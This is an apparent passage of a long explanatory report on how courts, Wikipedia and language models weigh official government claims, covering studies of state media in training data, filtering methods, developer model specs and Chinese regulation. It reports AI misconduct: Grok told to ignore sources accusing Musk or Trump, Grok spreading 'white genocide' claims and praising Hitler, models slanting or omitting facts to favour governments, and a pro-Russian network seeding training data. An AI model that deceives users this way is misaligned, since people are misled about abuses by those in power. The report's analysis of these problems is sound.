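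The compilers looked for cases in which judges distrusted the government and did not count those in which judges accepted its account, so the tally can't show how often the presumption fails. It also includes rulings in which a judge rejected one witness's testimony without discussing the presumption. The growth is still striking, and so are some of the rulings.

Judges have given different reasons for setting the presumption aside. One judge, who blocked government measures against Harvard, refused to apply it to conduct "so unusual and therefore irregular on its face". That reasoning concerns the particular act and would apply to any administration. Judge Mary McElroy, a Trump appointee, went further in a dispute over subpoenas for patients' records at a Rhode Island hospital. She found that the Justice Department had made false claims, and endorsed the view that the presumption "no longer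 holds" for the department, as ProPublica reported. Because her reasoning concerns the department's credibility, it could count against the department's lawyers in unrelated cases.

Judges ordinarily look only at the record an agency supplies, but a judge who loses trust in the agency can demand more. In February 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered the Department of Education to hand over internal material about its real reasons for laying off staff. The department had said the cuts would make it more efficient, while senior officials were saying in public that they meant to close it. The Supreme Court had already let the layoffs go ahead in July 2025, so the ruling came too late for many of the staff.

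The most important decision so far concerns Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The president may remove a governor only "for cause". On 20 August 2025 a housing official published a letter accusing Cook of claiming two homes at once as her main residence to get cheaper loans. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour and tried to fire her five days later. In June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to let the removal take effect. It held by five votes to four that the law entitled her to notice and a chance to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

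The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) wrote that its review was deferential but did not require it to show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". The Court had used the same phrase in 2019, when it found that the first Trump administration had given a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Dissenting in *Cook*, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that precedent required the Court to presume that the president's reasons were valid and the facts behind them true.

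Lawyers disagree about how far the decision goes. Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* reads it as permission to question a president's motives, and Adrian Vermeule, a conservative law professor who dislikes the ruling, reads it similarly. A narrower reading is safer, because the majority was interpreting "cause" in one statute, with the central bank's independence in mind, and did not decide whether the accusation against Cook was true. The Court has also repeatedly sided with the administration in emergency rulings, including some where challengers said the government was acting irregularly. The presumption therefore survives, but lower courts now have more room to find that a challenger has overcome it.

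### Wikipedia's rules on sources

Wikipedia's editors summarise what others have published. They can't question witnesses or demand files, so their rules are about which publications they may cite and for what.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy lets editors cite a self-published or questionable source for information about itself, as long as the material is "neither unduly self-serving nor an exceptional claim". The material must also not concern third parties or unrelated events, there must be no reason to doubt its authenticity, and the article must not rely mainly on such sources. An editor could cite an interior ministry's website for the minister's name or a prison's address, but not for a claim that the prison treats its inmates well. The rule against claims about third parties would also exclude the ministry's account of how an inmate died.

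Editors have long argued over whether a government's publications count as self-published. Even when they decide that a document isn't self-published, they may treat it as a primary source and write "according to the ministry". They would probably treat the American death-certificate figures this way.

Wikipedia editors rate news outlets, including state media, in public discussions on a noticeboard. They usually choose among four ratings: generally reliable, usable with extra care, generally unreliable, and deprecated, which means editors should normally not cite the outlet. An editor who took no part in the discussion then reads the arguments and writes up the result. Editors deprecated the Russian broadcaster RT in 2020. They rate the BBC and Radio Free Asia as generally reliable, although the BBC is publicly funded and the US government has funded Radio Free Asia.

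Wikipedia editors regard Xinhua, China's state news agency, as generally reliable for plain facts, except on subjects where the Chinese government may have a reason to spread propaganda. They also regard it as a good source for that government's position. An editor could therefore cite Xinhua for the opening date of a railway, or for China's statement that attendance at the Xinjiang centres was voluntary, but not as proof that attendance was voluntary.

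Wikipedia's source ratings have many critics. Larry Sanger, who co-founded the site, called in 2025 for it to end what he describes as source blacklists, and Senator Ted Cruz complained to the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, that the ratings favour the left. When editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation, as generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict in 2024, dozens of Jewish groups asked the foundation to step in. The foundation replied that volunteers make these decisions.

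Each of these critics has a stake in the outcome, but the procedure does have weaknesses. Anyone with an account can join a discussion, and often only a few dozen people do. Many participants on the English-language site live in Western countries and may find it easier to excuse an American-funded outlet than a Chinese one. They also tend to argue from errors that somebody has collected, which makes an outlet with determined enemies look worse than one that nobody has examined. A random sample of each outlet's stories would be fairer but would take far more work. The arguments are public, though, and anyone can ask for a new discussion.

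### Speaker, claim and evidence

| Rule | When it applies | Effect on the official account | What it looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ on official statements | A minister or senior officer gives evidence about their own state | Admissions gain weight, self-serving parts lose it | Speaker and claim |
| Strasbourg burden of proof | A healthy person is injured or dies in custody | The state must explain what happened or answer for it | Who holds the evidence |
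| Presumption of regularity | Someone challenges an official act in a US court | Judges accept it unless there is clear evidence against it | Speaker |
| Wikipedia on self-description | An editor cites a body about itself | Usable for modest, uncontroversial claims | Claim |
| Wikipedia's outlet ratings | Editors dispute an outlet's reliability | Ranges from normal use to near-total exclusion | Speaker, sometimes by subject |

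Suppose an interior ministry says that a prisoner died of a heart attack. The ICJ would give the statement little weight, because the ministry has an interest in the matter. The Strasbourg court would ask for a proper autopsy and hold the state responsible if it couldn't explain any injuries. An American judge might presume that prison officials had followed their procedures, but would still let the family present evidence that they hadn't. A Wikipedia editor would look for an independent source and, failing that, write that the prisoner died of a heart attack according to the ministry.

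Rules about the speaker are quick to apply, but they depend on a reputation that may be outdated or undeserved. Judging the claim itself is easier to do consistently, because an admission harms whichever state makes it. But a self-serving claim can be true, as Israel's denial of responsibility for the al-Ahli hospital explosion probably was. The Strasbourg approach depends least on anyone's opinion of the government, though judges must know that the state has the evidence, which is obvious for a death in a police cell and much less so for a bombed house in a war zone.

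All of these bodies also have safeguards that a chatbot normally lacks. Courts usually hear from opposing parties, and when the United States stayed away from the Nicaragua case, the judges themselves questioned Nicaragua's witnesses at length. Courts also take time to decide, and nearly eight years passed between the Turkish prosecutor's decision not to charge anyone over Salman's death and the judgment in Strasbourg. Two lower courts ruled in Cook's case before the Supreme Court did, and Wikipedia's editors can reopen a rating. The ICJ allows no appeal, but it publishes its reasons, so anyone can read why it discounted the Ugandan affidavit and disagree. A chatbot usually answers one person within seconds, with nobody from the ministry or the prisoner's family there to object.

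## How official accounts enter training data and change answers

Pretraining data often includes official wording with nothing to show that a government wrote it, because many websites copy such text without naming the source. In six studies, five of them on China, Waight and colleagues traced how this text reaches language models and affects their answers. A government scripts what newspapers print, the wording spreads across the web in that country's language, developers collect web text for training, and the trained model gives answers more favourable to the government.

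### Official wording in a Chinese training set

China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party body that supervises the press, sends newspapers scripts to print. The team took 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches party doctrine, and called the whole collection state-coordinated media. In the first study, they searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training set of web pages. About 189 million of those pages are in Chinese.

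A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article to score at least 0.2, on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (the same text). For example, two 104-word texts each contain 100 five-word sequences. If one copies a 24-word passage from the other, they share 20 sequences and score 0.2. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86% of them, and the other in 95%.

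About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. Among pages that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, they found that state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common. They also point out that 1.64% is 41 times the share of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but that comparison leaves out Wikipedia text copied onto other sites, while it counts state wording found anywhere on the web.

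Only 12.2% of the matching pages were on known government or news sites. Most of the matching pages mixed a passage of official wording with other text rather than reprinting a full article. Some probably copied from a scripted article, and others used stock phrases that Chinese officials and journalists often repeat. A developer who blocked every known state website would therefore leave most of this text in the training data.

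CulturaX is public, but the training data behind ChatGPT and Claude is secret, so the second study tested what those models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one meant changing less than 40% of the characters.

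The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The state phrases they completed included slogans about "Xi Jinping Thought", and the ordinary ones included the disclaimers that Chinese websites attach to reprinted articles. Models memorise little of their training data, so these rates are strong evidence that it contained state wording. They don't show that this wording affected the models' answers, since a model can complete a party slogan and still criticise the party.

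### Training a model on scripted news

To test the effect on answers, the third study changed a model's training. The team used Llama 2, a model from Meta that anyone can download and modify, in a version with 13 billion parameters. It had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions by training it further on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one kind:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
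- ordinary web pages from CulturaX

Each version then got the same English-language training in how to answer questions. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared that version's answer with one from a Llama 2 model trained without the Chinese documents, and picked the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra documents made no difference, GPT-4o would pick that version's answer half the time.

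GPT-4o picked the version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of document made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages said it is, while the version trained on scripted news said China is a democratic country. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

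This is the only one of the six studies that shows cause and effect in training, since the researchers chose the documents and kept the rest of the procedure the same. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles last, and later training data influences a model more strongly. Its training data also included almost no other Chinese text to offset them. The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, but the size of the change could be small or large.

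### The same question in Chinese and English

If state text mainly affects answers in its own language, a commercial model should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language each answer came from. For questions about China, the assistants rated the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

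The team repeated the comparison with more models, using GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as judges.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's larger model showed the larger difference. In several models, answers in Chinese were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The fifth study found the same difference with 952 questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In the ChatGPT records, half of the political requests in Chinese were for texts, such as school essays, which can spread official wording further because they may later end up on the web.

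The language audits are also experiments, but they vary the language of the question rather than the training data. They show that switching to Chinese changes the answer, but not why. The difference may come partly from patriotic bloggers who write in Chinese and never saw a government script, or from developers training their models to behave differently in different languages. The Llama 2 experiment makes it likely that state media explains some of the difference, but doesn't show how much.

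A more favourable answer may still be accurate. The judges compared the Chinese answer with the English one and didn't check either against the facts, and English-language writing about China has its own slant. None of the six studies measured how often a model repeated an incorrect official figure.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their main language. A single media system probably produces much of the text in each of these languages. The team asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the country's score on the NGO Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

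The local-language answers favoured the government more in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, they were about as favourable as the English answers or slightly less so.

This result is only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from the rest in many other ways. To test whether some languages produce more polite or positive text about everyone, the team asked about the United States and China in all the local languages, and the pattern did not appear. But a population that sincerely admires its rulers would also produce favourable text, and researchers can't easily separate admiration from control where criticism is a crime.

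By the time *Nature* published the paper in May 2026, the models used in the original tests had largely been retired, so the researchers repeated the main tests on newer ones. According to their account in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, GPT-5.5 again favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Across the newer models, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government valence was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

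The reruns used different methods, so the old and new numbers aren't directly comparable. A panel of six models judged most of the new answers, according to *Cross-National Audit*, the team's page on the 37 countries. The paper had used one judge for each company's models. The team also dropped every question that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the paper had sent refusals to the judges like any other answer. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%.

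Dropping a third of the questions could change the result substantially. Suppose a model favours the government in 60% of its answers and would have done so on 90% of the questions it refused. The true figure would be about 70%, but the rerun would report 60%. The rerun could also overstate the figure. *Model Audit*, which covers the Chinese-English comparison, gives refusal rates of 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the problem isn't confined to Chinese developers.

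Comparing languages has another weakness, which *Cross-Model Audit* was designed to address. A model that praises a government in every language will show almost no difference between them. The researchers therefore also compared models with each other, using the Bradley–Terry model, a method that resembles chess ratings. It gives each combination of model and language a strength s, so that:

P(A's answer is more favourable than B's) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

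In an invented example, one model's answers have a strength of 9 in Chinese and 8 in English, where a higher strength means more favourable to China, and another's have 2 and 1. The first model's Chinese answers would be rated more favourable than its English ones only 53% of the time, against 67% for the second. Comparing languages would therefore make the second model look worse, even though the first is far more favourable to China in both. The researchers cite DeepSeek V4 Pro as a real model that favours China in both languages.

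Newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*. Larger models generally memorise more, so a rise was likely. But the test had also changed. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much, and the scoring now accepted a match anywhere in the answer. The exact size of the increase is therefore weak evidence of how much more they memorised.

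Two of the seven researchers have financial interests in AI-related companies, and one accepted a job at Google DeepMind after the journal accepted the paper. These ties might give them some reason to blame governments rather than developers. However, the researchers have published their code and data, and developers could do something about the problem the paper describes.

### State media in web crawls

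The Chinese studies looked for wording and paid little attention to who published it. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) instead searched by publisher. They listed the web addresses of state media outlets around the world and extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public training sets. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Of these, 58 million are distinct; the rest are repeats, which occur because the training sets combine repeated crawls of the web.

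The researchers took each outlet's label from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses funding, ownership and editorial control. They merged its seven categories into two, outlets under government editorial control and outlets with editorial independence. All the state media from Australia, Britain and Canada are classed as independent, and all those from Russia and China as controlled.

A state-controlled outlet can still be accurate. The controlled group includes Al Jazeera, which belongs to Qatar, and Radio Free Asia, which Wikipedia's editors rate as generally reliable. State Media Monitor moved the American government's broadcasters from independent to controlled in 2025, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so an article that Voice of America published in 2015 counts as controlled.

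Among state media pages in English, the controlled outlets' share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. With the labels from 2022 it rose from 33% to 82%, so reclassification explains only a little of the trend. The 93% is easy to misread, because state media make up a tiny part of the English-language web. Multiplying the shares gives a clearer picture:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
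|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Editorially independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Government-controlled outlets made up only a slightly larger share of collected web pages in 2025 than in 2013, but editorially independent outlets almost disappeared from the collection. The number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled around 2016, but their share of the two groups' combined pages jumped to 93% after mid-2024, when many independent outlets blocked the software that collects web pages. By protecting their work from AI companies, these publishers have left mostly government-controlled news in the data, because governments are happy to let theirs be collected for free. Commercial developers can buy licences for news they are no longer allowed to collect, so their training sets may have changed less.

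State media are much more prominent in some smaller languages.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of those |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Someone who asks about the Xinjiang camps in Uyghur may therefore get an answer heavily influenced by the state media of a few governments, though not necessarily China's. Norwegian Nynorsk has almost the same share of state media as Belarusian, but all of it comes from editorially independent outlets, so the total share alone is a poor measure of the risk.

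The share for Chinese is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% of pages in CulturaX that contained state-coordinated wording. The two projects used different training sets and source lists, but one would expect this gap if most official wording reaches the web through other people's sites. Counts by web address, including those for Uyghur and Belarusian, probably understate how much official text models are trained on.

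Li and colleagues also compared Russian and Ukrainian state media. Their English sample had 215,984 articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. They sorted the factual statements in these articles into 1,476 topics, of which more than 1,100 contained statements only from the Russian side. On Crimea, which Russia seized from Ukraine in 2014, a Russian article describes the peninsula as "rejoining" Russia, while a Ukrainian one describes Russia as annexing it. The two sides were far more even in their own languages, where 236 of 247 topics had statements from both.

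### Disputed territories

State articles can also affect an answer without the model being trained on them, if a search retrieves them. Live search raises other problems, but Li and colleagues ran a controlled version using only their dataset. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, counting translations separately. For example, the question of whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine appears in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Before answering, the model received the most relevant articles from one of two pools. The first held only state media from the country whose language the question was in, and the second held state media from every country with a claim to the territory.

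The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored the answers in three ways: how often the English answer agreed with Wikipedia, how often a model gave the same answer in different languages, and how much agreement with Wikipedia depended on whose language the question was in.

The models' answers differed more between languages when they were given only one country's state media than when they were given the mixed pool. The answers differed most with English articles, which governments publish mostly for foreign readers. With these articles, the gap in agreement with Wikipedia exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R, meaning that questions in one side's language got Wikipedia's answer more than twice as often as questions in the other's. Either the English articles are more one-sided or the models give more weight to English text, but the experiment doesn't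 show which.

The mixed pool made every model more consistent across languages but also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. State media reduced that agreement in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8, as expected, since the answers were scored against Wikipedia. A lower score could mean that the model had absorbed propaganda, or that it had read a reasonable case for a claim Wikipedia doesn't favour. The models are also old by late 2026 standards, and the researchers have not yet repeated the test on newer ones.

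### Answers about wars

In an early study of question language, Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular air strikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish ones. The model's estimates were about a third lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and it couldn't check its numbers by searching. But the study measured whether users get different figures for the harm a government has done, which the tests of favourable answers don't measure.

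Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested much newer models: GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. He wrote ten statements that favour Russia's case in the war in Ukraine and ten that favour Ukraine's. One says that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO. Each model rated its agreement with every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which gave 67,200 ratings. He then calculated:

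balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones

The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a negative balance favours Ukraine. The models favoured Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

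Chupilkin assigned languages to countries and found that the balance was correlated with public opinion and government policy. Where the models leaned less towards Ukraine, people tended to have a better opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and governments tended to support Ukraine less often in UN votes (0.38 across 183). Among 41 donors, countries whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to have given more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 between balance and aid). The pattern held in all three models and when he removed any one topic.

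State propaganda is one possible explanation, but Chupilkin didn't trace any text from a government to a training set. Swedish and Polish newspapers may be pro-Ukrainian because their journalists and readers are. A model may also work poorly in some languages. If it can barely process Sango, it will tend to give both sides middling scores, which moves the balance towards zero and makes answers in Sango look more favourable to Russia. Translation errors could have the same effect, because software both translated the statements and checked the translations. Neither problem explains the 25-point gap between Russian and Ukrainian well, since models are competent in both languages.

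### Filtering, reweighting and labelling

Developers can leave state text out of the training data. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe how the Latvian company Tilde did this for Russian when it trained a model for 34 European languages. First they removed websites on blocklists, including Russian state outlets that the European Union has banned, which they regard as a legal duty. They still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they tend to share, and deleted the groups about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

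They argue that Russian text about the war reflects what people are allowed to say rather than what they think, because Russian law punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison. They also worried about deliberate interference. A network of pro-Russian websites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into training data than to reach readers. Good Authority reports that Waight's team found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models, but expects them to try.

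Tilde's argument for filtering is sound, but deleting whole topics is too crude. A Russian exile's article against the war uses many of the same words as a state broadcaster's article for it, so the filter will have removed both. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost some of the social and cultural nuance found in sources such as forums. They have not tested the model for political bias, so nobody knows whether the filter worked. They also filtered only Russian, arguing that their other languages come from places where people can express a range of views. But one of those languages is Turkish, and Li and colleagues class 93.5% of non-English pages from Turkish state media as controlled.

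Removing official websites altogether would do more harm. About 1.65% of the Chinese pages in CulturaX come from government or court sites. Without them, a model would lose laws, court documents and statistics along with the press releases. It would also lose evidence against the government, such as the 2018 regional law that undermined China's denial of the Xinjiang camps. Excluding the American military's website would also remove its admissions of civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. The slogans would remain in the training data, because most pages that contain them are on other sites.

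Reweighting keeps official text but changes how often the model is trained on it. Suppose 900 pages repeat a ministry's account of a prison and 100 report what former prisoners say. Using each of the 100 pages nine times would even the balance, but models begin to memorise pages word for word after three or four repeats, so Bergmanis and colleagues used no document more than 2.5 times. At that limit, the ministry's pages would still outnumber the prisoners' by 3.6 to 1, down from 9 to 1. The developer could instead drop eight of every nine ministry pages, which is feasible in Chinese but not in Uyghur, where there is little text to spare.

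Removing repeats is a milder form of reweighting. It would cut WorldStateMedia by half without anyone having to decide which governments to distrust. Repetition adds no evidence, which is why a court gives ten newspaper stories with one source no more weight than that source. But most pages with scripted wording aren't exact copies, so software that looks for whole duplicates would leave them in. A stricter filter might delete an NGO's report for quoting the official statement it criticises.

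Developers could keep every article and label it with its source. They could put a line before each one, such as "Xinhua, controlled by the Chinese government", so that the model learns to connect claims with the people who make them. That would preserve laws and admissions, and it addresses the cause of the problem more directly than deletion does. But a label based on the web address would miss official wording on private sites, and a label that records who controls a broadcaster goes out of date when a government takes it over or gives it up. Even an accurate label doesn't ensure that the model gives the source the right weight. None of the studies described here tested labels in training, so the benefit of labelling is still a guess.

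Developers could also have a model use evidence from several languages, regardless of the question's language. The simplest way is to translate each question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. Waight and colleagues warn that this would hide the difference between languages without removing powerful institutions' influence on the text. It would also favor whoever publishes the most in English, and on Crimea Russia does so by a wide margin.

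Much of the evidence against English-speaking governments is also missing from English text, such as the Arabic posts behind Airwars' count of civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. A chatbot that answered an Arabic speaker's question about a coalition air strike from English text alone might miss posts by people near the strike and rely mostly on the coalition's own statement.

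## What developers' rules and governments' demands do to the answer

Developers can use post-training and the system prompt to correct some of the slant that a model picks up from official text, or to add to it. Governments have noticed, and some now tell developers what they expect.

An answer can favour a government through refusal, omission or repetition of the official line. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, illustrates refusal and omission with a request for the story of Tiananmen Square (OpenAI, 2025). In one bad answer, the model declines to discuss it. In another, the model describes the square's monuments and parades, perhaps accurately, but never mentions the 1989 massacre. A model that repeated the official line would say that the army had put down a counter-revolutionary riot.

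Readers can see a refusal and look elsewhere. They will notice an omission only if they already know what is missing. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about abuses by governments, with these invented results:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 40 | 2 |
| Leaves out the main accusation | 5 | 30 |
| Repeats the official line as fact | 5 | 20 |
| Answers accurately | 50 | 48 |

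Model B misleads its users 50 times and model A 10 times, but an auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that model A was far worse.

### What developers tell their models

For factual questions, the 2025 Model Spec told models to use "evidence-based information from reliable sources". It did not rank governments among those sources. It also told models to give each view space according to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it, but these two criteria can conflict. For example, many people in China may accept the official account of the Xinjiang camps, while the leaked manual and the satellite images contradict it.

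The Model Spec ranks instructions, starting with OpenAI's fixed rules, followed by its system messages, the developer who built the application, the user, and finally guidelines that a model may set aside when the context suggests it. Text on a web page normally has no authority, so a model doesn't have to follow an instruction on a ministry's website to praise the minister. The ranking doesn't settle whether the model should believe the website's claims.

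The ranking matters a lot if the ministry is the developer. Under the 2025 rules, an objective point of view was only a default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should comply even though the user may not know about the instruction. Explicit instructions could also override the rule against lying. An interior ministry could therefore have built a chatbot that defended the police's record whatever the evidence. OpenAI warned that using its models to mislead people might break its usage policies, but that safeguard works only if the company finds out and is willing to act against a government customer.

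OpenAI has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* mention an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Official claims often reach a chatbot as premises in users' questions. Someone who asks why inflation in Argentina was so low in 2010 is assuming that the government's figure is correct, and an answer that explains the low inflation relies on the same assumption.

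A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new edition groups its guidance under five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. It keeps objectivity as the default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because they seem likely to prefer it. It should therefore not give Russia's version of the war in Ukraine just because a question is in Russian.

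These changes are modest. The 2025 edition already required an explicit instruction to override the objective default. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the ranking of instructions essentially the same. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. Disputes over official claims are often difficult, because a ministry and an NGO may contradict each other while the ministry holds the records. Under the new edition, models should also follow relevant social norms by default, which could encourage silence in a country where custom forbids criticism of the king.

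In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to match their confidence to the evidence, even where this puts them at odds with "official scientific or government bodies". That rules out deference in the sense used here. It also rules out reflexive distrust, because a model that dismissed a well-run census would be as badly calibrated as one that believed every denial.

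The constitution does not specify how much weight a particular official claim deserves. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to strict rules because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. A model with good judgement could trust a statistics bureau's audited job figures and discount a spokesman's denial, which a simple rule about governments would not allow. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. Readers cannot tell from the constitution whether Claude treats Turkey's claims and America's alike, so someone has to test it.

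Anthropic's rules for businesses that build on Claude are stricter than OpenAI's were in 2025. A business can tell Claude to avoid a subject, but Claude should still tell users that it can't help with that subject, and the business may not make Claude deceive them with false information. A ministry could therefore get refusals from Claude more easily than falsehoods. But Claude's constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company also makes specialised models that don't fully fit it. In June 2025 Anthropic announced a set of models for American national security agencies, so the public rules may not fully describe how those models treat the government's claims.

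xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has told its model to distrust authority. It began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change had made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The published prompt told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In July 2025 xAI added that Grok should assume subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and should not avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness, though it mainly blamed older instructions that a software change had reactivated.

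Distrusting both authority and the media doesn't help much when they disagree. A model that discounted both equally would have no reason to prefer the Guardian's count of American police killings to the government's much less accurate one. It would have to look at how each side counted, which xAI's wording allowed but gave no guidance on how to do.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk owned xAI and was also leading Trump's effort to cut the federal government. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. One sentence in the system prompt had been enough to exclude a class of evidence about the president, and users learned of it only because Grok's answers revealed its instructions.

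Google and Meta have published less detailed aims. Under Google's guidelines, its Gemini app should give several points of view on political topics. Meta said when it released Llama 4 in April 2025 that it wanted the model to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Presenting both sides works well for an argument about tax rates. But if the question is whether guards beat a prisoner to death, such an answer gives the ministry's account and the family's without saying which one the autopsy supports.

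### What governments require

China regulates generative AI services more directly than any of these companies' rules do. Its Interim Measures, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

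The Chinese committee that sets cybersecurity standards described how to test a model in a technical document of February 2024. Providers had to put together banks of questions and check samples of the answers:

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
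| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The test questions that a model should answer had to cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so a provider couldn't pass by training its model to say nothing about China. The model could refuse no more than 15 of a sample of 300 such questions, and its answers on political subjects had to comply with rules that protect the country's image. These tests reward a model for refusing the most sensitive questions and giving safe or official answers to the rest. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

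The Interim Measures exempt models that providers don't offer to the public in mainland China. But a company that serves Chinese users has to train a model that complies, and it has little reason to train a separate one for everyone else. When it publishes the model for anyone to download, people in Brazil or Kenya get a model trained to satisfy Chinese regulators.

The United States has no equivalent licence, but the federal government is a large customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which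 is less neutral than it sounds because the order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

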